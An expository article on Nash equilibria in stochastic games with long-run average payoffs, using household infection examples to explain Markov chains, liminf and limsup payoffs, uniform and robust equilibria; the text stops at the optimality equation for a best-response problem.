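# Nash equilibrium with long-run average payoffs in games with a randomly changing state

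## Games with a random state and payoffs averaged over time

A stochastic game is played over many periods while its circumstances, called the state, change partly at random. The state can be the size of a fish stock, the condition of the climate, or which people in a house have an infection. In each period the players choose actions, which together with the current state determine each player's payoff and the probability of each possible next state. Because play has no fixed end, each player needs a rule for turning an endless stream of payoffs into a single number, and one natural rule is the average payoff per period over a very long time. A Nash equilibrium is then a choice of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise their own long-run average by changing only their own strategy.

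*Uptake of Diagnostic Tests by Livestock Farmers* applies such a game to animal disease and lists three differences from a static game. The modeller has to specify payoffs for several states, specify the probabilities of moving between them, and count the payoffs of future states as well as the present one. The farmers in that model discount the future, giving next year's payoff a weight between 0 and 1 relative to this year's. A long-run average gives every period the same weight, so what happens in the first year, or the first thousand years, affects the result only by changing later states.

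### The parts of the game

Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, builds a finite stochastic game from five ingredients:

- a finite set of players;
- a finite set of states;
- for each player $i$ and state $z$, a finite set of actions $A^i(z)$ (one action for each player makes an action profile $a$);
- a stage payoff $r^i(z,a)$, which is what player $i$ earns in a period with state $z$ and profile $a$;
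- transition probabilities $q(z' \mid z,a)$, the chance that the next state is $z'$.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a house and an infection is going around. The game has four states: neither is ill, only Ana is, only Ben is, or both are. Each day, each player chooses whether to take precautions. Taking precautions and being ill both lower a player's stage payoff. The transition probabilities give the chance of each state the next day.

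Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools* describes the same order of play in every period. The players know the current state, choose their actions, see what everyone chose and collect their stage payoffs, and then chance draws the next state. The probabilities for the next state depend on the past only through the current state and actions, but the modeller can include more of the past in the state itself. If recovery depends on how long someone has been ill, for example, the modeller can split "ill" into "first day ill", "second day ill" and so on, though this adds states.

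A strategy is a rule that gives a player's action, possibly a random one, after every history the player can observe. For example, Ana might wear a mask until the first day Ben goes without one, and never after that. A Markov strategy uses only the date and the current state ("wear a mask in January if Ben is ill"). A stationary strategy uses only the current state ("wear a mask if Ben is ill"). With two actions and four states, Ana has $2^4 = 16$ stationary strategies that involve no randomising, but infinitely many strategies that use the history. Much of the theory concerns when a player can ignore those that use the history.

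A player using a mixed strategy draws one complete plan before play begins, while a player using a behavioural strategy randomises afresh after each history. Sorin explains that, because players in this model remember everything they have seen and done, Kuhn's theorem gives every strategy of either kind a counterpart of the other kind that produces the same probabilities over courses of play, whatever the opponents do.

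Once every player has a strategy, the starting state and the transition probabilities fix the odds of every possible course of play. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, set out the main ways of evaluating the resulting payoffs $r_1, r_2, \dots$ A game with a known last period $n$ uses the plain average $\frac{1}{n}(r_1 + \dots + r_n)$. A discounted game uses

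$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \lambda(1-\lambda)^{t-1} r_t ,$$

where the discount rate $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and each period counts for a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the one before. The long-run average is the limit of the plain average as $n$ grows, or a stated substitute where that limit does not exist.

Write $\gamma^i(\sigma)$ for player $i$'s expected payoff, under whichever evaluation the modeller has picked, when the players use the strategy profile $\sigma$ from a given starting state. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if

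$$\gamma^i(\sigma) \;\ge\; \gamma^i(\tau^i, \sigma^{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every strategy } \tau^i,$$

where $\sigma^{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone except $i$. In words, each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. If no player can gain more than some small ε by deviating, the profile is an ε-equilibrium.

Some authors restrict which strategies players can use. *A Payoff-Based Policy Gradient Method in Stochastic Games with Long-Run Average Payoffs* (2024) defines equilibrium using only stationary strategies, including for the player who deviates. One advantage is that the average payoff then always converges.

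### One person and one infection

That convergence comes from the theory of Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the odds of the next state depend only on the present one. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, points out that the state of a stochastic game follows a Markov chain whenever all players use stationary strategies. The smallest useful example needs only one person, who for the moment has no choices to make. When healthy, this person catches an infection with probability 0.02 a day. When ill, the person recovers with probability 0.2 a day. A transition matrix holds these numbers, with a row for today's state and a column for tomorrow's, healthy first:

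$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & 0.02 \\ 0.20 & 0.80 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $\pi$ be the long-run share of days spent ill. Over a long time the person must fall ill as often as they recover, so $0.02(1-\pi) = 0.2\pi$, which gives

$$\pi = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.2} = \frac{0.02}{0.22} = \frac{1}{11} \approx 9.1\%.$$

The average spell lengths give the same fraction, since a healthy spell lasts 50 days and an illness 5, and 5 days out of 55 is one eleventh. The pair (10/11, 1/11) is the stationary distribution of the chain, which means that if these are the probabilities of being healthy or ill today, they are also the probabilities tomorrow.

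The effect of the starting state fades over time. The gap between the two columns below is multiplied by 0.78 each day, because the chance of being ill tomorrow is 0.80 for someone ill today and 0.02 for someone healthy today, a difference of 0.78.

| Days from now | Chance of being ill, if healthy today | Chance of being ill, if ill today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 35.3% |
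| 10 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 30 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Starting ill rather than healthy adds a total of $1/0.22$, or about 4.5, days of illness over all time. Those days raise the average share of time spent ill by 1.2 percentage points over one year and by 0.12 over ten years, and the effect shrinks to zero as the period grows. With discounting, the starting state affects the average at any positive discount rate. At a rate of 5% a day, the weighted share of time spent ill is 26.6% for someone who is ill today and 7.3% for someone who is healthy. At 0.1% a day, the shares are 9.5% and 9.0%, already close to the long-run average.

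The long-run average payoff is the sum, over all states, of the stage payoff in each state times the long-run share of time spent there. If the stage payoff is −1 on a day of illness and 0 on a healthy day, the average is −1/11. A stationary strategy determines the chain's transition probabilities and therefore the average. For example, if the person can take precautions that cut the daily risk of falling ill from 0.02 to 0.01, doing so reduces the share of days spent ill to 0.01/0.21, about 4.8%.

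### When the starting state does matter

The infection chain behaves so simply because each state leads back to the other. A larger chain may have several recurrent classes. A recurrent class is a set of states that the process never leaves once it enters, and within which it keeps revisiting every state. States outside all recurrent classes are transient, meaning that the process eventually stops visiting them.

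Now suppose that each day someone who is ill gains lifelong immunity with probability 0.15, becomes chronically ill with probability 0.05, and otherwise stays ill. "Immune" and "chronically ill" are now absorbing states, which the process cannot leave, so each forms a recurrent class by itself. "Healthy" and "ill" are transient. Someone who starts in either transient state eventually becomes immune with probability 3/4 and chronically ill with probability 1/4. Their expected long-run share of time spent ill is therefore 25%, although the share in any single life is either 0 or 100%. For someone who starts immune, the expected share is 0.

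*Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* (Vrieze, 1987) describes how the long-run average payoff generally depends on the starting state. Within a recurrent class, the long-run shares of time spent in each state form a unique stationary distribution, and the average payoff is the same from every starting state in the class. From a transient state, the expected average payoff is the weighted average of the classes' average payoffs, with weights equal to the probabilities of ending up in each class.

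The averages converge for every finite Markov chain, even if the day-to-day probabilities never converge. Neyman states this classical result in the chapter on Markov chains. For example, if someone is ill exactly every second day, the probability of illness alternates between 0 and 1 forever, but the average share of ill days tends to one half.

Either of two conditions ensures that the starting state doesn't affect long-run average payoffs when players use stationary strategies. A game is irreducible if, under every stationary profile, every state can be reached from every other. It is unichain if every stationary profile produces exactly one recurrent class, possibly with transient states. Theorems about "irreducible" games may use different definitions. Vrieze's irreducible games have no transient states, whereas Neyman (2026) allows them, provided that the recurrent class is the same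 set of states under every pure stationary profile.

### Why infection makes it a game

In the one-person example, nobody's behaviour affects the daily risk of 0.02. The SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) model drops that assumption, and the risk to each healthy person rises with the number of people infected. Recovery brings no immunity, so people can catch the infection again at once.

Hota (2025), in *Evolution of Epidemic and Human Behavior*, writes down a version for a large population whose members choose whether to protect themselves. Let $y$ be the infected share and $\gamma$ the recovery rate (a separate use of the letter from the payoff above). Then $y$ changes at the rate

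$$\dot y = \big( (1-y)\,\beta_{\text{eff}} - \gamma \big)\, y ,$$

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \big(z_S + \alpha(1-z_S)\big)\big(\beta_u z_I + \beta_p(1-z_I)\big).$$

Here $z_S$ and $z_I$ are the shares of susceptible and of infected people who go unprotected. Protection multiplies a susceptible person's risk by $\alpha < 1$. The parameters $\beta_u$ and $\beta_p$ measure how readily unprotected and protected infected people, respectively, pass on the disease. The effective infection rate $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ depends on whether people in both groups protect themselves.

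If behaviour stays fixed and $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds $\gamma$, the infected share settles at $1 - \gamma/\beta_{\text{eff}}$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.2$, $\beta_u = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, and infected people take no precautions. If susceptible people take none either, half the population is infected in the long run. If half of the susceptible people protect themselves, $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ drops to 0.25 and the infected share to 20%. If all of them do, $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.1, below the recovery rate, and the disease dies out. People who take no precautions therefore benefit a great deal from the precautions of others.

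In the model in *Bi-Virus SIS Epidemic Propagation under Mutation and Game-theoretic Protection Adoption* (2025), two strains mutate into each other, and the long-run share of people infected with each strain also falls as more people adopt protection. In a simulation in *SIS Epidemic Containment under Game-theoretic Rational Learning* (2026), behaviour and infection kept oscillating, with an average of about 39% of people cooperating and 27% infected. When people instead revised their behaviour by a rule that allows for error, average cooperation stayed at 50% and average infection was lower.

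The state of an epidemic also affects behaviour, since people are more careful when more of those around them are ill. *Understanding Nash epidemics* describes this loop, in which individuals adjust to the state of an epidemic that their own behaviour has generated. How much one person can change the state depends on the number of players. *Bayesian Persuasion for Containing SIS Epidemics with Asymptomatic Infection* (2023) assumes a population so large that a single person's choice leaves the infected share unchanged, so each person responds only to the current share. In Ana and Ben's game, one person's choice does change the state. If Ana avoids the infection this week, Ben is less likely to catch it from her next week, and so less likely to give it back to her the week after. Even if she cares only about her own health, she has to consider how her action affects the state. A stochastic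 game adds this calculation to an epidemic model, which needs it when there are only a few players.

### Where the theory came from, and what to call it

The theory begins with Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) calls his model the first general dynamic model of a game. It had two players, one player's gain was the other's loss, and play had a positive probability of stopping after every period. Discounting is the special case in which this probability is the same number $\lambda$ after each period. Period $t$ then takes place with probability $(1-\lambda)^{t-1}$, so the expected total payoff equals the discounted payoff up to a constant factor. Shapley proved that such a game has a value, meaning an amount that one player can guarantee winning at least and the other can guarantee losing at most, and that both players have optimal stationary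 strategies. In 1964 Fink and Takahashi independently extended the result to Nash equilibria of discounted games in which the players' interests need not be opposed.

Gillette removed the stopping in 1957, in "Stochastic games with zero stop probabilities" (the title given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry). Without stopping or discounting, the total payoff can grow without bound, so Gillette used the average. Gillette argued that both players have optimal stationary strategies in two classes of games, the irreducible ones and those in which only one player at a time has a real choice, but the proof relied on an invalid extension of a theorem about limits of series. Hoffman and Karp proved the result for irreducible games in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966) and gave an algorithm that converges to a solution. Liggett and Lippman pointed out Gillette's error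 in 1969 and proved the result for the other class. Gillette's paper also contained an example, now known in a slightly altered form as the Big Match, in which strategies that ignore the history do badly.

"Long-time Nash equilibrium" is not a standard name, so searching this literature for it turns up little. The nearest term is the "long-time behavior" of equilibria as a finite horizon grows. *Turnpike Estimates and Limiting Behavior for N-Player Differential Games under Displacement Monotonicity* (2026) studies this behavior in continuous-time games. Each player's equilibrium cost there is a term proportional to the horizon, plus a correction that depends on the starting position and an error that vanishes as the horizon grows. The expected number of ill days in the infection chain has the same form. Over $n$ days, it is close to $n/11$, plus about 4.1 for someone who starts ill or minus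 about 0.4 for someone who starts healthy.

The usual names are these:

- *Limiting-average* equilibrium, for an equilibrium of the infinite game in which each player's payoff is the long-run average.
- *Undiscounted* equilibrium, in most papers the same thing. *Feedback autocratic strategies in stochastic games* (2026), for instance, calls the long-run average the undiscounted payoff and states what replaces the limit when there is none.
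- *Ergodic* equilibrium, common in work on control and continuous-time games, where authors also write "average-cost".
- *Uniform* equilibrium, which is a different kind of requirement. For every ε, a single strategy profile has to be an ε-equilibrium, with nearly the same payoffs, in all sufficiently long finite games and in all discounted games with sufficiently patient players.

The first three names specify one payoff for a single infinite game. A uniform equilibrium has to work across a family of games, so an equilibrium for the long-run average is not necessarily a uniform one.

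## Choosing the long-run payoff and the definition of equilibrium

In a finite game, the average payoff converges when players use stationary strategies. But a definition of equilibrium has to cover other strategies too, because a player can deviate to one that depends on the date or the whole history. The average may then have no limit, and the modeller has to decide what to use instead of the limit.

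### An average that never settles

Suppose nobody in Ana and Ben's house is ill, and Ana earns 1 on each day she goes without a mask and 0 on each day she wears one. She goes without a mask for 1 day, wears one for 2, goes without for 4, wears one for 8, and continues to alternate, doubling the length each time.

| Length of block | Daily payoff in block | Days so far | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
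| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 0.714 |
| 8 | 0 | 15 | 0.333 |
| 16 | 1 | 31 | 0.677 |
| 32 | 0 | 63 | 0.333 |
| 64 | 1 | 127 | 0.669 |

Each block is one day longer than all the earlier blocks together, so the latest block always makes up more than half of the record. The average is exactly 1/3 at the end of every block with a mask, and $2/3 + 1/(3n)$ at the end of a block without one, where $n$ is the day on which the block ends. The average therefore swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

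The size of the swings depends on how fast the blocks grow. With blocks of length 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the latest block becomes a negligible share of the days so far, and the average tends to 1/2. If each block is $r$ times as long as the one before, the average eventually swings between $1/(1+r)$ and $r/(1+r)$. Neyman gives an example in which the payoff switches on days $n^n$ (days 1, 4, 27, 256 and so on). The ratio between successive blocks then grows without limit, and the average repeatedly comes close to both 0 and 1.

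Ana's plan depends only on the date and involves no randomness or change of state, so even a Markov strategy can leave a game without a long-run average payoff.

### Four substitutes for the limit

Let $\bar r_n$ be the average payoff over the first $n$ periods. Its limit inferior (liminf) is the largest number $L$ such that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the average eventually stays above $L - \varepsilon$. Its limit superior (limsup) is the smallest number $U$ such that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the average eventually stays below $U + \varepsilon$. Both exist whenever payoffs are bounded, and they are equal exactly when the average converges. With Ana's doubling blocks, the liminf is 1/3 and the limsup is 2/3.

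When play is random, the modeller also has to decide whether to take the expectation before or after the limit. Suppose Ana tosses a fair coin before the first day. On heads she follows the plan above, and on tails she does the opposite every day. One plan pays 1 whenever the other pays 0, so her expected payoff is 1/2 on every day and her expected average is 1/2 at every horizon. Yet her actual average swings between 1/3 and 2/3 whichever way the coin lands. The four possible long-run payoffs always stand in this order:

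$$E\big[\liminf \bar r_n\big] \;\le\; \liminf E[\bar r_n] \;\le\; \limsup E[\bar r_n] \;\le\; E\big[\limsup \bar r_n\big].$$

Here the four values are 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3. The outer inequalities follow from Fatou's lemma, a standard result on exchanging limits and expectations. The outer versions evaluate each course of play separately and then average the results, which suits a player who will live through only one course of play. The inner versions first average over all courses of play at each date, which is closer to the view of a health authority that adds up illness across many separate households.

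All four versions agree whenever the average converges with probability 1, even if the limit is random. In the earlier example of an illness that ends in lifelong immunity or chronic illness, they all give 25%.

Papers define the long-run payoff differently. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, use the limit of the expected averages and note that it may not exist for general strategies. *Stationary Anonymous Sequential Games with Undiscounted Rewards* uses the limsup of the expected averages. A reader also has to check whether a model uses payoffs or costs, because the limsup is the optimistic choice for payoffs but the pessimistic one for costs. The limsup of a payoff is minus the liminf of the corresponding cost.

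The choice also affects zero-sum games. If Ana wins what an opponent loses and both use the liminf, the doubling blocks give Ana 1/3 and the opponent −2/3, so the payoffs no longer sum to zero. Hansen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the value of the game as a number for which the maximising player can guarantee nearly that much in expected liminf, and the minimising player can keep the expected limsup from rising much above it. Mertens and Neyman proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value, so the choice between liminf and limsup does not affect the value of those games.

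Similarly, a strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium under all four versions if each player's expected liminf under the profile is at least the expected limsup that player could get from any deviation.

### Exact, approximate and uniform equilibrium

To show the starting state $z$, write $\gamma^i(z,\sigma)$ for player $i$'s long-run payoff in the chosen version. A game has an exact Nash equilibrium if

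$$\exists \sigma \;\; \forall z, i, \tau^i: \quad \gamma^i(z,\sigma) \ge \gamma^i(z,\tau^i,\sigma^{-i}).$$

It has ε-equilibria for every ε if

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \exists \sigma \;\; \forall z, i, \tau^i: \quad \gamma^i(z,\sigma) \ge \gamma^i(z,\tau^i,\sigma^{-i}) - \varepsilon.$$

In the second statement ε comes before $\sigma$, so the profile may change as ε shrinks, and there may be no profile that works for ε = 0. *Equilibria in Repeated Games with Countably Many Players and Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a single player who chooses 0 or 1 in every period. The payoff is the long-run frequency of 1s (a limsup) if that frequency is below 1, and 0 if it equals 1. Choosing 1 in 99 periods out of 100 earns 0.99, and choosing it in 999 out of 1,000 earns 0.999, but no strategy earns 1. Hansen and colleagues note that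 a two-player zero-sum game with ordinary average payoffs may also have only near-optimal strategies.

ε needs to be chosen carefully because it is an amount per period. If each period is a day and payoffs count days of illness, then in an equilibrium with ε = 0.01 a player could still avoid 3.65 days of illness every year by deviating. Even in an exact equilibrium, a player may have a deviation whose total gain grows without limit, provided it grows more slowly than the number of periods.

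Neither definition involves games that end. For that, Solan, in *Uniform Equilibrium*, defines a uniform equilibrium payoff. Let $\gamma_n$ be the expected average over $n$ periods and $\gamma_\lambda$ the discounted payoff at rate $\lambda$. A vector $g$, with one number for each player and starting state, is a uniform equilibrium payoff if

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \exists \sigma, n_0, \lambda_0 \;\; \forall i, \tau^i, z, \; n \ge n_0, \; \lambda \in (0,\lambda_0):$$

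$$\gamma^i_n(z,\sigma) + \varepsilon \;\ge\; g^i_z \;\ge\; \gamma^i_n(z,\tau^i,\sigma^{-i}) - \varepsilon,$$

and the same inequalities hold with $\gamma_\lambda$ in place of $\gamma_n$. Together the two inequalities limit the gain from any deviation to 2ε.

The definition fixes the profile $\sigma$ before the horizon $n$, so the players can adopt it without knowing when the game will end. If each horizon could have its own profile, the equilibrium requirement would be trivial, because a game with a known last period and finitely many states and actions always has an exact equilibrium, by Nash's theorem. A deviating player, however, may know the horizon. Ana may know that she will move out on day 1,000 and stop taking precautions a week before, and a uniform equilibrium has to keep even her gain from doing so small.

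Neyman's definition mentions only the finite averages, because the discounted half then follows. The argument covers any weights $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$ that add up to 1, and rests on the identity

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} w_t r_t \;=\; \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,(w_n - w_{n+1})\, \bar r_n .$$

The coefficients on the right are non-negative and also add up to 1, so a discounted payoff is a mixture of plain averages over different horizons. Horizons shorter than $N$ have a combined weight of at most $(N-1)w_1$, which is small when the player is patient. For example, at a discount rate of 0.1% a day, averages over fewer than 100 days have a combined weight of about 0.5%. Bounds that hold for all long averages therefore also hold, with a little more slack, for the discounted payoff of every patient player.

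An exact equilibrium of the infinite game can fail this test badly. Suppose Ana is the only player and chooses a payoff of 1 or 0 each day, switching between them on days $n^n$ as in Neyman's example. She evaluates her payoffs by the limsup of their average. That limsup is 1, the most she can get, so her plan is an exact best response. But at the end of each long block of zeros her average is close to 0, and in a game that ended there she could have gained nearly 1 by choosing 1 every day.

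### Which deviations, and from which starting state

To say "for every $\tau^i$", we must specify which strategies $\tau^i$ can be. The smallest useful set contains only constant behaviour, such as always wearing a mask or never wearing one. Lesigang and colleagues study repeated games, with no changing state, in which checking these constant strategies is enough. The games are additive, meaning that a player's payoff is the sum of one term that depends on their own action and another that depends on their opponent's. They look for equilibria in reactive strategies, which respond only to the opponent's previous action.

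For example, suppose wearing a mask lowers the wearer's payoff by 1 and raises the other person's by 3. Ana's long-run payoff then depends only on how often she and Ben each wear one. If Ben's strategy is reactive, how often he wears a mask depends only on how often Ana does. Whatever strategy Ana uses, she would therefore get the same payoff if she ignored the past and wore a mask equally often. That payoff is a weighted average of her payoffs from "always" and "never", so one of these two must be a best response.

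Suppose both people use the rule "wear a mask if the other person did yesterday". If both start with a mask, each earns 2 a day forever. Against this rule, "always" also earns 2 and "never" earns 0, so the pair is an equilibrium. If both start without a mask, neither ever wears one and each earns 0, although either could earn 2 by switching to "always". So whether the pair is an equilibrium depends on the first day's behaviour, even when payoffs are averaged over the long run.

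Checking only constant deviations is not enough once the state changes, since Ana may do best by wearing a mask only when Ben is ill. Stationary deviations cover that case, but they can miss others if the opponent's strategy uses the history. Suppose Ben does the shopping, which is worth 1 to Ana, on exactly those days when her choices on the two previous days differed. Wearing a mask doesn't affect Ana's payoff, and Ben's payoff is always the same. If Ana makes the same choice every day, she earns 0. If she wears a mask with probability $p$ each day, she earns $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/2. If she alternates, she earns 1. Tossing a coin each day is therefore a best response among stationary strategies, but it earns only half as much as alternating.

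Some models instead use open-loop strategies, in which each player commits at the start to a list of actions, one per date. Amir, in *Stochastic Games in Economics and Related Fields*, notes that committing to such a list hurts a single decision maker when the model involves chance, but not otherwise. For example, a schedule of precautions drawn up in January cannot take account of who falls ill in March. An equilibrium among open-loop strategies is therefore of little use for describing people who can see who is ill.

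The definition of equilibrium should also specify the starting state. Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs*, first define an ε-equilibrium for one starting state and then require it for all of them. The difference is large when some states are permanent. For someone who starts with lifelong immunity, every strategy is a best response, including one that would be reckless for a healthy person without immunity. If players can use the history, equilibria for each starting state can be combined into a single profile that works for all of them, because players know where play began and can follow the matching equilibrium. Stationary strategies cannot depend on where play began, so for them the two requirements can differ.

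### Averaging against discounting

A finite outbreak has no effect on a long-run average payoff, however severe it is. Suppose one way of life lets in an outbreak on the first day that harms Ana as much as 1,000 days of illness, with no harm afterwards. Another prevents the outbreak with precautions that are as bad for her as 0.01 days of illness per day, forever. The long-run average payoffs are 0 and −0.01, so the first way of life has the higher average. If Ana instead adds up her payoffs over a finite horizon, the first is better only when the horizon is longer than 100,000 days, or about 274 years. With discounting, she prefers it only if her discount rate is below 0.001% a day, or about 0.4% a year.

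An outbreak can affect the long-run average payoff if it changes which states the players can reach later. Flesch and Solan make this point for all payoffs that depend only on the distant future. For example, an illness that turns chronic lowers the long-run average, but one that everybody recovers from does not.

Discounting and averaging can also give different results for payoff streams that never settle. As the discount rate tends to zero, the discounted payoff from Ana's doubling blocks has no limit either, but it swings only between about 0.497 and 0.503. At a low discount rate, the discounted payoff combines average payoffs over many long horizons, so most of the swings cancel out.

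Amir reports that economists using stochastic games have worked only with discounted payoffs. Interest rates are positive, and it is unnatural in economics for events in finite time to be irrelevant. He considers the undiscounted case of economic models "relevant only as a robustness check on a model with discounting".

The strength of this objection depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades compared with the discount rate. In the one-person infection chain, that effect shrinks by 22% a day. At a discount rate of 5% a year, starting ill rather than healthy raises the weighted share of ill days by only 0.06 percentage points, so the long-run average approximates the discounted payoff very well. If the effect shrank by 2% a year instead, as it might for a chronic condition, the difference would be about 71 percentage points. Amir's objection is decisive in that case, so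 the modeller should discount.

### What a small error in time preference does

Neyman makes the robustness check precise. Each player evaluates payoffs with weights that never increase over time and add up to 1, which covers discounting, finite averages and many other valuations. The distance between two valuations is the largest difference between their weights in any period. An average over 1,000 days gives each day a weight of 0.001, and an average over 10,000 days gives each day a weight of 0.0001, so the two are less than 0.001 apart even though one horizon is ten times the other.

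The question is whether players can choose one profile that still works if the modeller has the valuations slightly wrong. Let $U$ be a set of valuation profiles, each of which lists one valuation per player. A strategy profile $\sigma$ is a robust ε-equilibrium for $U$ if

$$\gamma^i_u(z,\tau^i,\sigma^{-i}) \;\le\; \gamma^i_w(z,\sigma) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } u, w \in U \text{ and all } i, z, \tau^i.$$

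Taking $u = w$ shows that $\sigma$ is an ordinary ε-equilibrium for every valuation profile in $U$. Taking $\tau^i = \sigma^i$ shows that no player's payoff varies by more than ε across $U$. A game has robust equilibria if, for every ε, there is a $\delta$ such that every set $U$ of diameter less than $\delta$ has a robust ε-equilibrium.

Neyman proves that a game with finitely many states has robust equilibria if and only if it has a uniform equilibrium payoff. In that case, finitely many neighbourhoods cover all possible valuation profiles, including impatient ones, and each neighbourhood has a single strategy profile that works throughout it.

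One direction is easy. All very patient valuations lie close together, so a profile that is robust on a small set containing them works for all long horizons and all low discount rates at once. The proof of the other direction is clearest for a single player who wants to guarantee a payoff against everyone else. The player picks a cut-off date and, until then, plays well in a finite game that ends with a final payoff based on the long-run value of the state reached. From the cut-off on, the player switches to a strategy that is good for all long horizons. The combined strategy works for all valuations near a given one, and by compactness, finitely many such neighbourhoods are enough.

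The tolerance ε is essential here. In another of Neyman's examples, one action yields 1 today and 0 forever after, and the other yields 0 today and 1 forever after. A player who puts a weight of 0.49 on today should choose the delayed payoff, and one who puts 0.51 on it should choose the immediate one. When the weight is near 0.5, an arbitrarily small error in it can reverse the exactly optimal choice, but the wrong choice lowers the payoff by only 0.02 at a weight of 0.49 or 0.51.

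These theorems partly answer Amir. The undiscounted theory does serve as a check on discounted models, and a model passes that check exactly when it has a uniform equilibrium payoff. The theorems give no such role to an equilibrium that is exact only for one version of the long-run average, such as Ana's plan with switches on days $n^n$. They also cover only errors in time preference. Neyman leaves open how far the results hold when there are errors in the transition probabilities, which are often the least certain numbers in an infection model. Robust play may also require strategies that use the history, although memoryless ones suffice in irreducible games. It is not known whether every finite game has a uniform equilibrium payoff, although all those with two players do.

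### Payoffs that depend only on the long run

Existence is much easier to prove in repeated games, which are stochastic games with only one state. In *Existence of equilibria in repeated games with long-run payoffs*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2022) show that every repeated game with tail-measurable payoffs has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, provided that each player has finitely many actions and there are finitely or countably many players. Payoffs are tail-measurable if changing the actions in finitely many periods never changes them. Flesch and Solan (2022) point out in *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs* that the liminf and limsup of the average payoff have this property, but the discounted payoff does not.

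The proof uses each player's minmax value,

$$\bar v^i = \inf_{\sigma^{-i}} \, \sup_{\sigma^i} \, \gamma^i(\sigma^i, \sigma^{-i}),$$

which is the lowest level to which the others can hold player $i$ down. Since the past has no effect on payoffs, this value is the same after every history. In the 2021 preprint, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues construct strategies that give every player at least the minmax value minus ε/2 with probability 1. It follows that at least one fixed sequence of actions gives everybody that much. The players agree to follow this sequence, and if anyone departs from it, the others hold that player to the minmax value plus ε/2 from then on. The periods before the punishment starts count for nothing, so a deviation gains at most ε.

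This result was already known for finitely many players with ordinary average payoffs. The theorem extends it to any tail-measurable payoff and to infinitely many players, where a game played only once may have no ε-equilibrium. The preprint gives the example of a game by Voorneveld in which infinitely many players each choose 0 or 1 and want to be in the minority. Played once, this game has no ε-equilibrium for small ε. In the repeated version, a player wins by being in the minority in all but finitely many periods. If the players are numbered from 0, player $i$ can choose 0 in the first $i$ periods and 1 from then on. Only finitely many players then choose 1 in any period, so 1 is always the minority choice. Every player therefore wins, and none can gain by deviating.

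A changing state undermines the argument at its first step, because the minmax value now depends on the state. Suppose Ana can become immune only by catching a mild infection from Ben, and that she is sure to catch it if neither wears a mask. Ben can hold her payoff to 0.2 by always wearing a mask, but once she is immune she earns 0.9 whatever he does. An agreement that gives Ana 0.5 is well above her initial minmax value of 0.2, which would be enough to sustain it in a repeated game. But on the first day that the agreement has Ben without a mask, Ana can take hers off and become immune, after which Ben can no longer punish her by holding her to 0.2.

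Random changes of state also make deviations harder to detect. In a repeated game, the players can agree on a fixed sequence of actions, and everyone sees a departure from it at once. When chance picks the next state, they cannot fix the course of play in advance, and they may also need to randomise their actions. The others can then learn little from a single action about whether a player has deviated. In the constructions that Solan describes, the players run statistical tests on one another's behaviour and punish the first player to fail.

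In their paper on shift-invariant payoffs, Flesch and Solan prove that games with two players and finitely many states have an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. They assume that removing the first period from a course of play never changes its payoff, a slightly stronger condition than tail-measurability. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) lists existence for three or more players among the main open problems of game theory, even when the payoff is an ordinary long-run average.

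## Finding one player's best response

A modeller can look for an equilibrium by solving one player's best-response problem at a time. When the other players use stationary strategies, this problem is a Markov decision process, a stochastic game with one player. The theory of these processes is essentially complete for finite games.

### How the other players drop out

Suppose Ana's health is the only thing that changes from day to day, and Ben may bring an infection home from work. When Ana is healthy, her risk of falling ill is 0.01 on a day when Ben wears a mask at work and 0.03 on a day when he doesn't. Ben tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to wear one. Ana acts without knowing how the coin landed, so her risk is 0.02 a day, as in the one-person infection chain, and she can treat it as if it came from nature.

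The same averaging works in any finite game. Let $s$ be the state, $a$ the action of the player in question, and $\sigma(b \mid s)$ the probability that the others choose the actions $b$ in state $s$. The player then faces the transition probabilities and payoffs

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\, q(s' \mid s,a,b), \qquad r(s,a) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\, r^i(s,a,b).$$

*Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) uses these formulas for discounted payoffs, but they also hold for average payoffs. The player's problem has the same states as the game.

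On each healthy day, Ana can now take precautions, which lower her payoff that day by 0.03 and cut her risk of falling ill from 0.02 to 0.01. On each sick day she earns −1, has no choice to make, and recovers with probability 0.2. She wants to know whether the precautions are worth taking.

### The optimality equation

If the best long-run average is the same from every starting state, it solves the equation

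$$g + h(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') \Big] \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

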